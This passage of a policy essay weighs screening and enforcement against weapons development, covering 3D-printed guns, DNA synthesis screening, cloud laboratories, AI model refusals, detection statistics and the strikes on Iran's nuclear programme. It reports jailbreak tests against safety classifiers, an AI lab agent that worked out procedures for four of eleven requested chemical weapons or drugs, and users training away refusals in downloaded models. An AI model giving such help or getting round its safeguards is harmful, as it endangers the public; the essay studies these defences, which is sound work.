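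Colorado outlawed knowingly printing a potentially working gun or gun component instead of regulating the printers. Everytown Research wants regulation that would make it impossible to print a gun. New York and California cannot achieve this by regulating new sales, because more than 3 million 3D printers already exist worldwide.

In October 2026 San Diego County tried to apply controls further up the supply chain by suing Polymaker, which makes the plastic filament that printers use. It accused the company of marketing filament for illegal guns. Filament would be an attractive target for controls because printers use it up and owners must keep buying more. But nearly all of it becomes something harmless, and the same spool can be made into a toy or a gun frame. The Supreme Court has upheld restrictions on kits that buyers can quickly assemble into guns, though Justice Neil Gorsuch added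 that "few would call a pile of unfinished logs a table". Controls applied earlier in the supply chain also interrupt more lawful work for each gun they prevent.

### DNA to order

Order screening is much better suited to companies that make DNA to order than to printers. A researcher sends the sequence as text, so the order describes the product exactly. The work also takes specialised equipment, and fairly few companies do most of it.

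Software first compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. It usually also compares the proteins the DNA would encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the closest match is a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a biologist at the company reviews the result. Many flagged sequences turn out to be harmless, because dangerous microbes share most of their genes for basic functions with harmless relatives. For example, a gene that helps a bacterium digest sugar isn't dangerous just because the plague bacterium also has it.

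The company also confirms the customer's identity and institution, and checks the name against government lists of people and organisations it may not trade with. If the sequence is dangerous, the company asks what the work is for and whether the laboratory is equipped to do it safely. A vaccine developer can therefore obtain a sequence that the same company would refuse to send to an unknown buyer at a private address. The company thus checks both the sequence and its intended use, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines lists with a general rule.

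Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Smaller companies can use free screening tools, including one from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva and another from SecureDNA, which checks orders in encrypted form.

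Membership doesn't guarantee good screening, and nonmembers still supply a fifth of the market. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, tested 38 suppliers by covertly ordering fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the companies do not appear to have broken any law. But the result suggests that a voluntary system can miss most of a careful tester's orders even when its written rules are good.

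AI can make forbidden orders harder to recognise as well as easier. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They found that the repaired software caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

### Who has to screen

The US government has relied on conditions attached to research funding to encourage screening. A framework published in April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. It also covered the makers of machines that produce DNA. A company that sold only to privately funded customers could avoid the requirements. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His administration's AI plan that July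 called for enforceable screening and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which would help stop someone from taking a refused order to another supplier. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require suppliers to screen orders.

Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA, to check orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can become law.

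A legal duty to screen orders would help honest companies too. Screening takes staff time and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. If every supplier in a large market has to screen, none of them loses business to the others by doing so. Suppliers elsewhere could still undercut them unless the law also covers imports.

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, so no outside supplier reviews the order. Current models mostly make short pieces, but NTI predicted in 2023 that the machines would make much longer ones within a few years. A manufacturer can check who buys a machine, but the buyer may resell it, so checking only the first customer is not enough. The manufacturer can also build in screening, for example by having the machine send each sequence to a server for approval.

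This looks much like the printer problem, but enforcement is more likely to work. Few companies make these machines, which cost far more than a hobbyist's printer, and many need special chemicals that the manufacturer can refuse to sell to an unverified owner. However, older synthesisers without any screening are still in use, and laboratories buy and sell them second-hand.

### Laboratories that run themselves

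A cloud laboratory does experiments for customers who may never visit it. The customer writes instructions on a computer, and robots mix the liquids, run the instruments and send back the data. Emerald Cloud Lab in California sells this service, and Carnegie Mellon University has built a similar laboratory for its researchers.

The operator of a cloud laboratory knows more than a DNA company, which knows which sequence a customer wants but not what the customer will do with it. The laboratory's computers record every ingredient and step, and can keep records of the customer's earlier experiments for comparison. An AI could therefore notice when ten individually harmless requests add up to something dangerous. It could also pause an experiment partway through. If the laboratory doesn't stock dangerous pathogens, even a customer who fools the software will make little progress.

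AI now often writes the instructions as well. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory then tested. The model used the results of each round to plan the next. When no chemist reads each request, someone has to build a check into the software to catch requests whose purpose a chemist would have questioned.

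There are few published tests of such safeguards. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent Autonomous Scientific Research Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described an AI system built on GPT-4 that could plan chemistry experiments and operate laboratory equipment. They asked it for 11 chemical weapons and illegal drugs, without letting it make any. It refused seven requests and worked out a procedure for the other four. The test is too small and too old to give an error rate for today's systems, but it shows the danger of letting the AI that plans an experiment also decide whether the experiment is allowed.

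ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant from the same period, used a separate check. It compared the requested molecule with lists of known chemical weapons and their ingredients, and stopped if it found a match. This check is more dependable than the planning model's own judgement for chemicals on the lists, but it doesn't help with new ones. A sensible laboratory would use both and have a person approve anything unfamiliar. It would also give the checking software its own access to the stockroom records, because someone may mislead the AI about an experiment and the AI may then pass on the misleading description.

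Cloud laboratories are few, so regulators could license them as they license other risky businesses. But someone a cloud laboratory turns away can rent an ordinary laboratory and do the work by hand, though this takes more skill and leaves a trail of purchases that other suppliers could notice.

### What an AI model's refusal adds

A language model also screens requests when it refuses to explain how to make a weapon, although it supplies only information. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with their stronger biological safeguards, according to the models' system cards (the safety reports developers publish with new models). The companies developed these safeguards for models that might give real help to people with little training. They train the model to refuse, and add separate programs that monitor conversations and can block dangerous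 answers. They may also close the accounts of people who keep asking.

Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested one version of this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using 10,000 artificial prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Of these prompts, 86 per cent succeeded without the extra programs and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The share of ordinary requests that the model refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points. These are good results, but real attackers can keep trying until something works, and the researchers wrote the test prompts before anyone could adapt to the new defence.

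An AI model's refusal to answer is weaker than a machine's refusal to build, because people can find the information elsewhere and keep it. A refusal to supply DNA works even against an expert who knows the sequence, because he still needs the molecule. Developers also publish some models for anyone to download, and users can run these without the monitoring programs and train away the refusals. Even so, a model's refusal may add weeks to a beginner's work and push him towards people and suppliers who could report him.

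The table compares these cases. False alarms here include lawful requests that the check correctly recognises as sensitive but wrongly refuses.

| Case | Choke point | False alarms | Installed equipment outside the rule | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Makers of copiers and image software | Few, mostly lawful reproductions | Older copiers and programs | Manufacturers, because the system is voluntary |
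| Gun-blocking printers | Sales of new printers | Rate unknown; pipes, brackets and props are likely causes | Millions of printers | Anyone who keeps an old printer, builds one or buys one elsewhere |
| DNA synthesis | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Harmless relatives of dangerous sequences; some vaccine research | Older synthesisers | Suppliers, wherever screening is voluntary |
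| Automated laboratories | The laboratory's operator | Research that resembles weapons work | Conventional laboratories | Anyone with a laboratory of their own |
| AI models' refusals | The company that runs the model | Some lawful questions about biology and chemistry | Models that people have already downloaded | Anyone who runs such a model |

A government adding one compulsory check should probably start with DNA orders. Much of the software exists, the large suppliers already use it, and the possible harm is far greater than from a printed pistol. Checking orders at the supplier also requires no camera in anyone's home. It would still be worth repeating the MIT researchers' test every year and publishing the results, because a supplier can follow every screening rule and still ship a forbidden order.

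## How many misses and false alarms the system could afford

The designers of an enforcement AI, like nuclear inspectors choosing an alarm threshold, can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. How many errors a society could tolerate depends on how many people would try to build a weapon, how much harm one successful attempt would do, and what happens to the people the system wrongly flags.

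### Misses

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200. Suppose a new technology lets any of them destroy civilisation single-handedly, and each tries once. To keep the expected number of successes below one, the system must stop more than about 99.988 per cent of the attempts.

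Even that would not be very safe, because if the expected number of successes is one, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the system would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 160,000.

The system would need to stop a smaller share of attempts if a single success would not end civilisation. Bostrom considers technologies that would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and suggests that these may be roughly equally likely. His threshold for the devastation of civilisation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.23 billion people. The table gives the share of attempts that the system would have to stop to keep expected deaths below that threshold or, in the last row, expected successes below one. The right-hand column assumes that only one in a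 hundred of the 8,200 has the necessary skill and equipment.

| Deaths per successful attack | If 8,200 people try | If 82 people try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 85% | none |
| 10 million | 98.5% | none |
| 100 million | 99.85% | 85% |
| 1 billion | 99.985% | 98.5% |
| Everyone | 99.988% | 98.8% |

"None" means only that the deaths would stay below Bostrom's threshold. Eighty-two attacks that each killed a million people would still kill about as many as the Second World War did.

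Bostrom argues that halving the number of potential attackers would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, and halving the number changes the outcome only if the original number was just large enough to cause devastation. By the same reasoning, a detection system that stopped half of all attempts would leave most of the risk in place. In the first four rows of the table, the system must cut its misses tenfold from each row to the next.

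### How many people want mass destruction

Bostrom supports the figure of one in a million with reasoning and examples rather than a count. He argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that somebody will choose almost any act, whether out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He also points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Few other groups are known to have tried anything similar, but this does not show that few people would want to, because someone who would use an easy weapon may never start work on a difficult one.

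Airline pilots provide some indirect evidence, because they already have the means to kill many people. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in 2013, killing 33 people, and a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing 150. Airlines employed roughly 300,000 pilots at the time, so about one in 150,000 did this within a decade, despite medical checks. That rate is higher than Bostrom's, but the crimes were far smaller, and a suicidal pilot may not want to destroy civilisation. The true figure could be well above or well below one in a million.

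The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating the residual as a fixed group of people. He argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise many of its members, so heavy surveillance could create new attackers, who would then seem to justify more surveillance. He recommends more effort on deradicalisation. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

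Such a backlash would matter less the more people the system stopped. If surveillance doubled the residual from 8,200 to 16,400 people but the system stopped 99 per cent of them, 164 would get through. If it stopped only half, 8,200 would get through, the same number as with no system, and the public would have given up its privacy with no benefit.

Bostrom anticipates part of Ćirković's argument. He writes that where one attacker is enough, reducing the number of people who would attack does not prevent devastation unless that number reaches zero. Ćirković thinks that deradicalisation could still delay devastation, and that even an easy technology would probably need a minimum number of people working together. If he is right that it takes a group, detection also becomes easier, because members have to recruit and talk to each other, and any of them might inform the police.

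There is also disagreement about how many people will ever have the means. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. He leaves open which is true, but notes that the answer depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can fight it. Vaccines might therefore reduce the harm from attacks that an enforcement AI misses, which would lower the detection rate it needs.

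### False alarms

If the system flags someone, the chance that the person is really a plotter depends on how rare plotters are. Bayes' rule gives that chance:

**chance that a flagged person is a plotter = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))**

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of the population who are plotters), *s* is the share of plotters the system flags, and *f* is the false alarm rate (the share of everyone else it flags).

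Suppose the system catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other people. With 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people, it would produce about 8,100 true alarms and 8.2 million false ones, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter. Catching every plotter would add just 82 true alarms. To make half of the alarms true, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

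These figures assume that the system assesses each person once. If it assessed everybody every day with the same error rate, it would raise 8.2 million false alarms a day. If the errors were independent, about 31 per cent of innocent people would face at least one false alarm within a year. In practice the errors would probably cluster on certain people. The system might flag the same amateur chemist every week, for example. Fewer people would then be affected, but repeated false alarms would make life miserable for some of them.

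Whether the public would accept this depends on what follows an alarm, which could be anything from a short conversation to a prison sentence. Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, many people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent to meet even that ratio, and about 810,000 innocent people would still go to prison.

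Watching a smaller group can help more than improving the software. Suppose all 82 people with the means to attack are among 820,000 laboratory staff, and the system watches only those staff. With the same error rates, it would produce 81 true alarms and 820 false ones, so about one flagged person in eleven would be a plotter. This is a strong statistical argument for guarding choke points, such as DNA suppliers, instead of monitoring everybody. However, the system would miss anyone who found a way to work outside the group.

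### Combining several checks

A weapons project may have to pass several checks, for example when someone orders DNA, buys equipment and rents a laboratory. If each of these three checks catches 90 per cent of projects independently of the others, only one project in a thousand gets past them all.

Real checks are rarely independent. A front company with a convincing licence might get past all three, especially if they rely on the same database or AI model. If 2 per cent of projects fall into a blind spot that all three share, the checks stop only about 98 per cent of projects. Of 8,200 attempts, about 172 would succeed, compared with 8 if the checks were independent. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help. Using different software suppliers and different kinds of evidence would help more, as would having a person who has not seen the earlier results review some of the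 cases.

Extra checks also produce more false alarms if any one of them can raise an alarm. Three checks with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent each would have a combined rate of almost 0.3 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would reduce the share of projects caught from 99.9 to 73 per cent.

It would be more practical to check everybody once and give a second test only to the people flagged. In the worldwide example, a second independent test with the same error rates would leave about 8,000 true alarms and 8,200 false ones, so about half would be true. It would also miss about 80 more plotters. The difficulty is again that the tests may not be independent, because an amateur chemist who looks suspicious on one test may look just as suspicious on the next.

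Guards at ports do something similar when they measure a lorry again after a radiation alarm. Suppose a port scans 10,000 containers a day and 1 per cent of them carry enough slightly radioactive cargo, such as ceramics, to set off the detector. The guards can clear those 100 false alarms a day if the second measurement is quick. But, as with BioWatch's soil bacteria, guards who have only seen harmless alarms may dismiss a genuine one, so a high false alarm rate can cause misses even if the detector picks up every real threat.

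### Looking for terrorists in data

The closest precedent for searching a whole population comes from the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials there considered using data mining (searching large sets of records for patterns) to find terrorists before they acted. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that this would fail. Jonas was an IBM engineer and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They cited a calculation that a system that was 99 per cent accurate would flag about 3 million of America's 300 million people. Investigating all of them would take resources away from better leads.

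Jonas and Harper describe a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made after the attacks. His software looked for people with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest links to terrorism. He eventually picked out 1,200 people as the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

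Asher's list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers, or one for every 240 names, compared with about one for every 16 million people in the country. Investigators could have checked everyone on the list in a few weeks. But the list missed the other 14 hijackers, hindsight probably accounts for much of its success, and because it used religion, most of the harm from its errors would have fallen on innocent Muslims.

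Jonas and Harper preferred to start with known suspects and trace their connections. Before the attacks, American officials already knew that two of the hijackers had links to al-Qaeda. One was listed in the San Diego telephone directory, and several others shared addresses, telephone numbers or credit cards. Someone who lives with a known terrorist is far more likely to be a plotter than a person picked at random, so this method starts with a much higher base rate. It cannot find a plotter who has no connection to anyone the authorities suspect.

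*The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale's (2007) testimony to the US Senate, argued that critics misunderstood how analysts would use data mining. Jonas and Harper had compared it with direct marketing, in which more than 90 per cent of the people a company targets buy nothing. Taipale replied that targeted advertising should be compared with sending the advertisement to everybody. If targeting raises the response from 2.5 to 5 per cent, it halves the cost of finding a customer. Any similar improvement, known as "lift", would help investigators decide where to look.

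Taipale is right that a method can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. But the worldwide system described above improves the odds a thousandfold and is still wrong about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags. That improvement may justify a closer look at someone, but it doesn't justify an arrest. Taipale accepted this limit and wanted investigators to use the results only to decide whom to examine further.

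The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) similarly concluded that automatically identifying terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Analysts who do not know what a threatening pattern looks like can only search for unusual behaviour. Most of that behaviour is innocent, so the search would produce more false leads than any reasonable number of investigators could follow. The council's committee was more favourable towards searching for patterns from earlier plots, or for the steps that an attack on a particular target would require. It said that nobody should be arrested, searched or denied rights solely because of a data mining result.

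The committee's objection rests partly on the base rate, which better software does not change, so the enormous improvement in AI since 2008 does not fully answer it. But the committee's conclusion concerned terrorism in general. A weapons project requires particular materials and equipment, so an enforcement AI would often have a clearer pattern to search for.

There is little public evidence on how well the actual programmes worked. When senators asked whether data mining had prevented any attacks, Harper (2007) answered that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it was effective.

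### What greater intelligence could change

A more capable AI could make following up alarms much less work. If each of the 8.2 million false alarms took an investigator an hour, a staff of about 4,600 could clear them in a year. If each took a week, the staff would have to be about 180,000. An AI that first read the relevant purchase records and research papers could clear many of the easy cases in minutes, leaving human investigators more time for the rest.

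The system could also combine clues that are almost worthless on their own. With one plotter per million people, the odds that a random person is a plotter are about one to a million. A clue that is ten times as common among plotters as among other people raises the odds tenfold, to one to 100,000. Six such clues would bring the odds to about even. Software might be able to weigh six weak clues for every person in a country, which no police force could do.

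The calculation works only if the clues are independent. People who buy laboratory glassware often buy gloves and solvents too, because they do chemistry, so an investigator may learn little more from all three purchases than from one. Software that counted them as three separate clues would greatly overestimate the danger from amateur chemists. A more intelligent system should make this mistake less often, if it has enough data to learn which purchases go together.

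However, as with plutonium accounts, intelligence cannot recover information that nobody collected. If one plotter in a hundred leaves exactly the same records as an honest researcher, the system will miss 82 of the 8,200 plotters unless it also flags the honest researchers. That is far more misses than the worst rows of the table allow.

The AI could ask for more information, perhaps by interviewing everyone with such records or sending someone to inspect their freezers. This might well work, but it would intrude on honest researchers as much as on plotters. It is also difficult to infer people's intentions from their behaviour. The National Research Council found good scientific support for detecting simple emotions from behaviour and physical signs, weak support for detecting deception, and none for detecting terrorist intent.

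Poor records cause further errors. The committee warned that when analysts link several databases, the results tend to be only as accurate as the worst of them. If a clerk confuses two people with the same name, the system may flag the innocent one and clear the plotter. An AI could notice some of these errors when databases contradict each other, but it cannot correct a wrong address that every database copied from the same form.

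### Few examples and changing opponents

A bank can train software to detect credit card fraud because it has many thousands of known cases and soon learns whether an alarm was right. Far fewer weapons plots and secret biological programmes are known. Jonas and Harper thought the same shortage of cases made terrorism impossible to predict. Taipale replied that analysts could train separate models on more common acts that often precede an attack, such as identity theft or setting up front companies, and combine the results. He also recommended using "red teams", people who plan mock attacks based on what is known about real ones.

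Mock plots could also help with testing. The National Research Council suggested hiding records of simulated or past terrorists in large databases to see whether the software found them. It regarded success on past cases as only a minimum requirement, because the next plot may be unlike earlier ones.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system is reliable enough, meaning that it misses fewer than one plot in 8,200, testers would have to run about 24,600 independent mock plots without a miss. Computers could generate that many, but variations on a few basic ideas would not count as independent tests. The result would also apply only to the kinds of plot that the testers had thought of.

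Plotters would also change their behaviour once they learned what the system looked for. Jonas and Harper argued that terrorists could defeat a search for unusual behaviour by acting as normally as possible. Taipale countered that avoiding detection takes effort and creates new chances to make mistakes. He said that British forces often watched the smaller roads near a roadblock during the conflict in Northern Ireland, looking for drivers trying to avoid it.

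Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on what the system watches. If the AI looks for odd travel or reading habits, a plotter can easily act normally. Doing without a scarce material is much harder, and a plotter who avoids every supplier that checks its customers may have to settle for worse equipment or trust a smuggler.

A plotter can also keep trying if a failed attempt has no consequences. Suppose a check catches 99 per cent of forbidden orders but only refuses them. If the errors are independent, someone who places ten orders has almost a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Promptly investigating the first refusal might stop the plotter from placing the other nine.

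## Intervening in time, and the cost of worldwide coverage

An investigation prevents a weapon only if it finishes before the plotter does. The clock starts when the project first shows a sign that the system could notice. From then on, the system succeeds only if:

**detection time + decision time + response time < time the project still needs**

Software can greatly reduce the time it takes to detect weapons work, but it can speed up the decision to intervene only as far as people let it decide for them. How quickly anyone can then respond depends on distances, locked doors and sometimes another government's consent.

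If the system looks only at intervals, luck matters too. Suppose a project shows signs for *L* days before the weapon is ready, checks come every *T* days and never miss those signs, and decision and response together take *R* days. Then:

**chance of stopping the project in time = (L − R) ÷ T**

The chance is zero if *R* is longer than *L*, and it can't exceed 100 per cent. A small laboratory might need only ten days for the detectable part of its work. If the police take three days to get a warrant and assemble a team, monthly checks would stop 23 per cent of such projects and weekly checks would stop all of them. If the police took one day instead of three, monthly checks would still stop only 30 per cent.

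A nuclear programme usually allows more time, though intelligence agencies disagree about how much. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that before the 2025 strikes American analysts thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks, but would need three months or more to build a weapon it could deliver. On those figures, monthly checks would leave governments more than two months to act. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. In that case monthly checks would catch only half of all attempts in time, even if governments reacted instantly.

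Governments rarely intervene in time. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had been failing to meet its obligations since 2019, but it did not refer the country to the UN Security Council until September 2026, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Israel attacked the day after the board's finding, and had presumably decided to do so earlier. An AI could have assembled the evidence in an afternoon, but the diplomats on the board could still have taken just as long to act.

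### From a refused order to an air strike

The table lists the means of intervention in order of force.

| Means | What it needs on the ground | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing supplies | Suppliers that cooperate, and few that don't | Everything the plotter has already bought |
| Remote shutdown | Networked machines that the owner cannot easily disconnect | Materials, and any machine that works offline |
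| Inspection | Permission to enter, instruments and trained staff | The whole project, unless somebody acts on the findings |
| Police entry | Legal grounds, protective equipment and a team nearby | Accomplices and copies of the plans elsewhere |
| Sabotage | Secret access to the equipment and long preparation | Staff, stocks of material and undamaged machines |
| Military strike | A known location and a weapon that can reach it | Deeply buried stocks, surviving experts and undiscovered sites |

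A more forceful intervention may leave more weapons material behind. Police can search a laboratory, remove the material and question the people who made it. A bomb may bury the material where nobody can count it, and may spread any stored chemicals or pathogens it hits.

Remote shutdown suits an AI best, because it takes seconds and nobody has to travel. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. The machines wouldn't start when they arrived because somebody had locked them remotely, though the thieves could still strip them for parts. A laboratory shutdown would need a more careful design, because cutting the power to a room containing dangerous microbes could stop the ventilation that keeps them inside. The AI should be able to halt the synthesiser but not the air filters.

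### Osirak, Syria and Natanz

Police entry works only where a government wants it to. Other governments have sometimes used sabotage or bombs against a state that was building the weapon itself.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq lost its most obvious route to plutonium, but then put far more money and people into enriching uranium in secret, the programme that inspectors missed until 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a working reactor when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which could also be true.

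Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 seems to have been more successful. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another. Syria had relied heavily on foreign help, apparently from North Korea, while Iraq had its own scientists and a lot of oil money. The Syrian project also depended on one building that took years to construct.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand of the roughly nine thousand centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It did not harm the staff or spread uranium over the countryside, but Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Peterson and colleagues also point out that once people understood how Stuxnet worked, less skilled attackers could reuse parts of a weapon they could never have built themselves. An enforcement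 AI that relied on sabotage would likewise make its tools available to others each time it used them.

### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran are the largest test so far of whether force can stop a nuclear programme. Israel bombed nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking Natanz, Isfahan and the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Both countries were acting on Iran's capacity to build a bomb. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, notes that neither presented intelligence suggesting Iran had decided to build one, and that Iran had declared all three sites to inspectors.

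The strikes destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). They also destroyed the plant at Isfahan that made uranium metal, which a bomb requires. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material and 13 declared facilities that the strikes did not affect.

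A second war began on 28 February 2026. The attacks concentrated on conventional military targets, but they also damaged the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severely damaged a heavy water plant. They damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr nuclear power station as well, which shows that a campaign against nuclear weapons can risk a nuclear accident.

The enriched uranium is the biggest uncertainty. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without large vehicles. One assessment puts 265 to 287 kg in the tunnels at Isfahan, up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest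 at Natanz, but nobody has been able to confirm this.

Davenport writes that America's top general told senators the country had no weapon able to destroy the deepest facilities at Isfahan. The attackers hit the tunnel entrances instead. By September 2025 Iran had regained access to at least one of the three entrances, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a Washington research group. The following February the IAEA saw regular traffic at the tunnels in commercial satellite pictures and asked to go in, but Iran refused.

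Before the first strikes, inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. In the three months to mid-November 2026, they visited only one place, Bushehr, twice, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. They have never seen a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is and has become "increasingly concerned" about it.

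Estimates of the delay differ widely. Those in the table come from Davenport, The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), and an interview with a former Israeli nuclear official in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*.

| Who | When | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the programme |
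| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich again |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | One to two years | Setback to the programme |
| US intelligence, according to unnamed sources | After the 2025 strikes, unchanged in May 2026 | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months | Time Iran would need to build a bomb |
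| Ephraim Asculai, former Israeli official | November 2026 | Possibly no more than another two or three years | Delay from the military damage |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Iran could need years to rebuild its large plants but only months to enrich a little uranium in a small one. Much also depends on the missing stockpile. Most of the enrichment work on that uranium is already done, so the delay is much longer if Iran can't reach it. The governments that ordered the strikes also had an obvious interest in longer estimates.

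American intelligence estimates imply that the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb by roughly half a year. But they also lengthened the IAEA's detection time at the enrichment sites from about a day to an unknown number of months. Whether the strikes made it easier to stop Iran from building a bomb therefore depends on how well spies and satellites can replace the inspectors, which outsiders cannot judge.

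Satellite pictures don't always show what a site is for. In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security reported unusually fast construction of an underground complex at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz, but could not tell its purpose. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* adds that Israel said the same week that it was ready to strike Iran alone. Software that searches satellite pictures would flag a site like this within days, but pictures of lorries, spoil heaps and fences don't show whether a tunnel will hold missiles or centrifuges.

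### What an AI could physically do

An AI's most useful means of physical action today are machines that are already connected to a network. A supervising AI could halt the robots in an automated laboratory like Ginkgo's, the synthesisers at a DNA supplier, and in principle any factory equipment that takes instructions from a central computer.

Drones would help an AI watch people more than physically stop them. Some police forces already launch drones from rooftops and have a camera over an address within minutes, well before a car arrives. A drone can follow a van or watch a back door, but it can't tell what the flasks inside a building contain. Armed drones are poorly suited to stopping work in a laboratory, because an attack could release dangerous material.

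Ground robots are further behind. Factories have more than four million industrial robots, but most are fixed in place and repeat a few movements. Bomb disposal robots can enter buildings, but a person usually controls them. A police officer in a protective suit is still a much safer choice for searching an unfamiliar laboratory, which involves opening jammed cupboards, reading handwritten labels and picking up a cracked tube without breaking it.

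Even the best robot would have to get inside a weapons site to stop the work there. Iran is building another underground site at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, and *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* (Vujanovic, 2026) reports that it could be beyond the reach of American bunker-busting bombs. Asked whether Iran had moved centrifuges there, President Trump answered, "They may have, we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). He threatened to bomb the mountain anyway. American forces had satellites, aircraft and months of war in which to find out, but they had nobody inside. The State Department has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

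An AI that ran much of industry, including chemical plants, warehouses, freight and power supply, could detect a suspicious purchase while filling the order, rather than from outside. It could detect the purchase, decide what to do and respond in under a second, all within one company's computers. A plotter would need equipment and workers that the AI did not manage, and those would become rarer and easier to notice.

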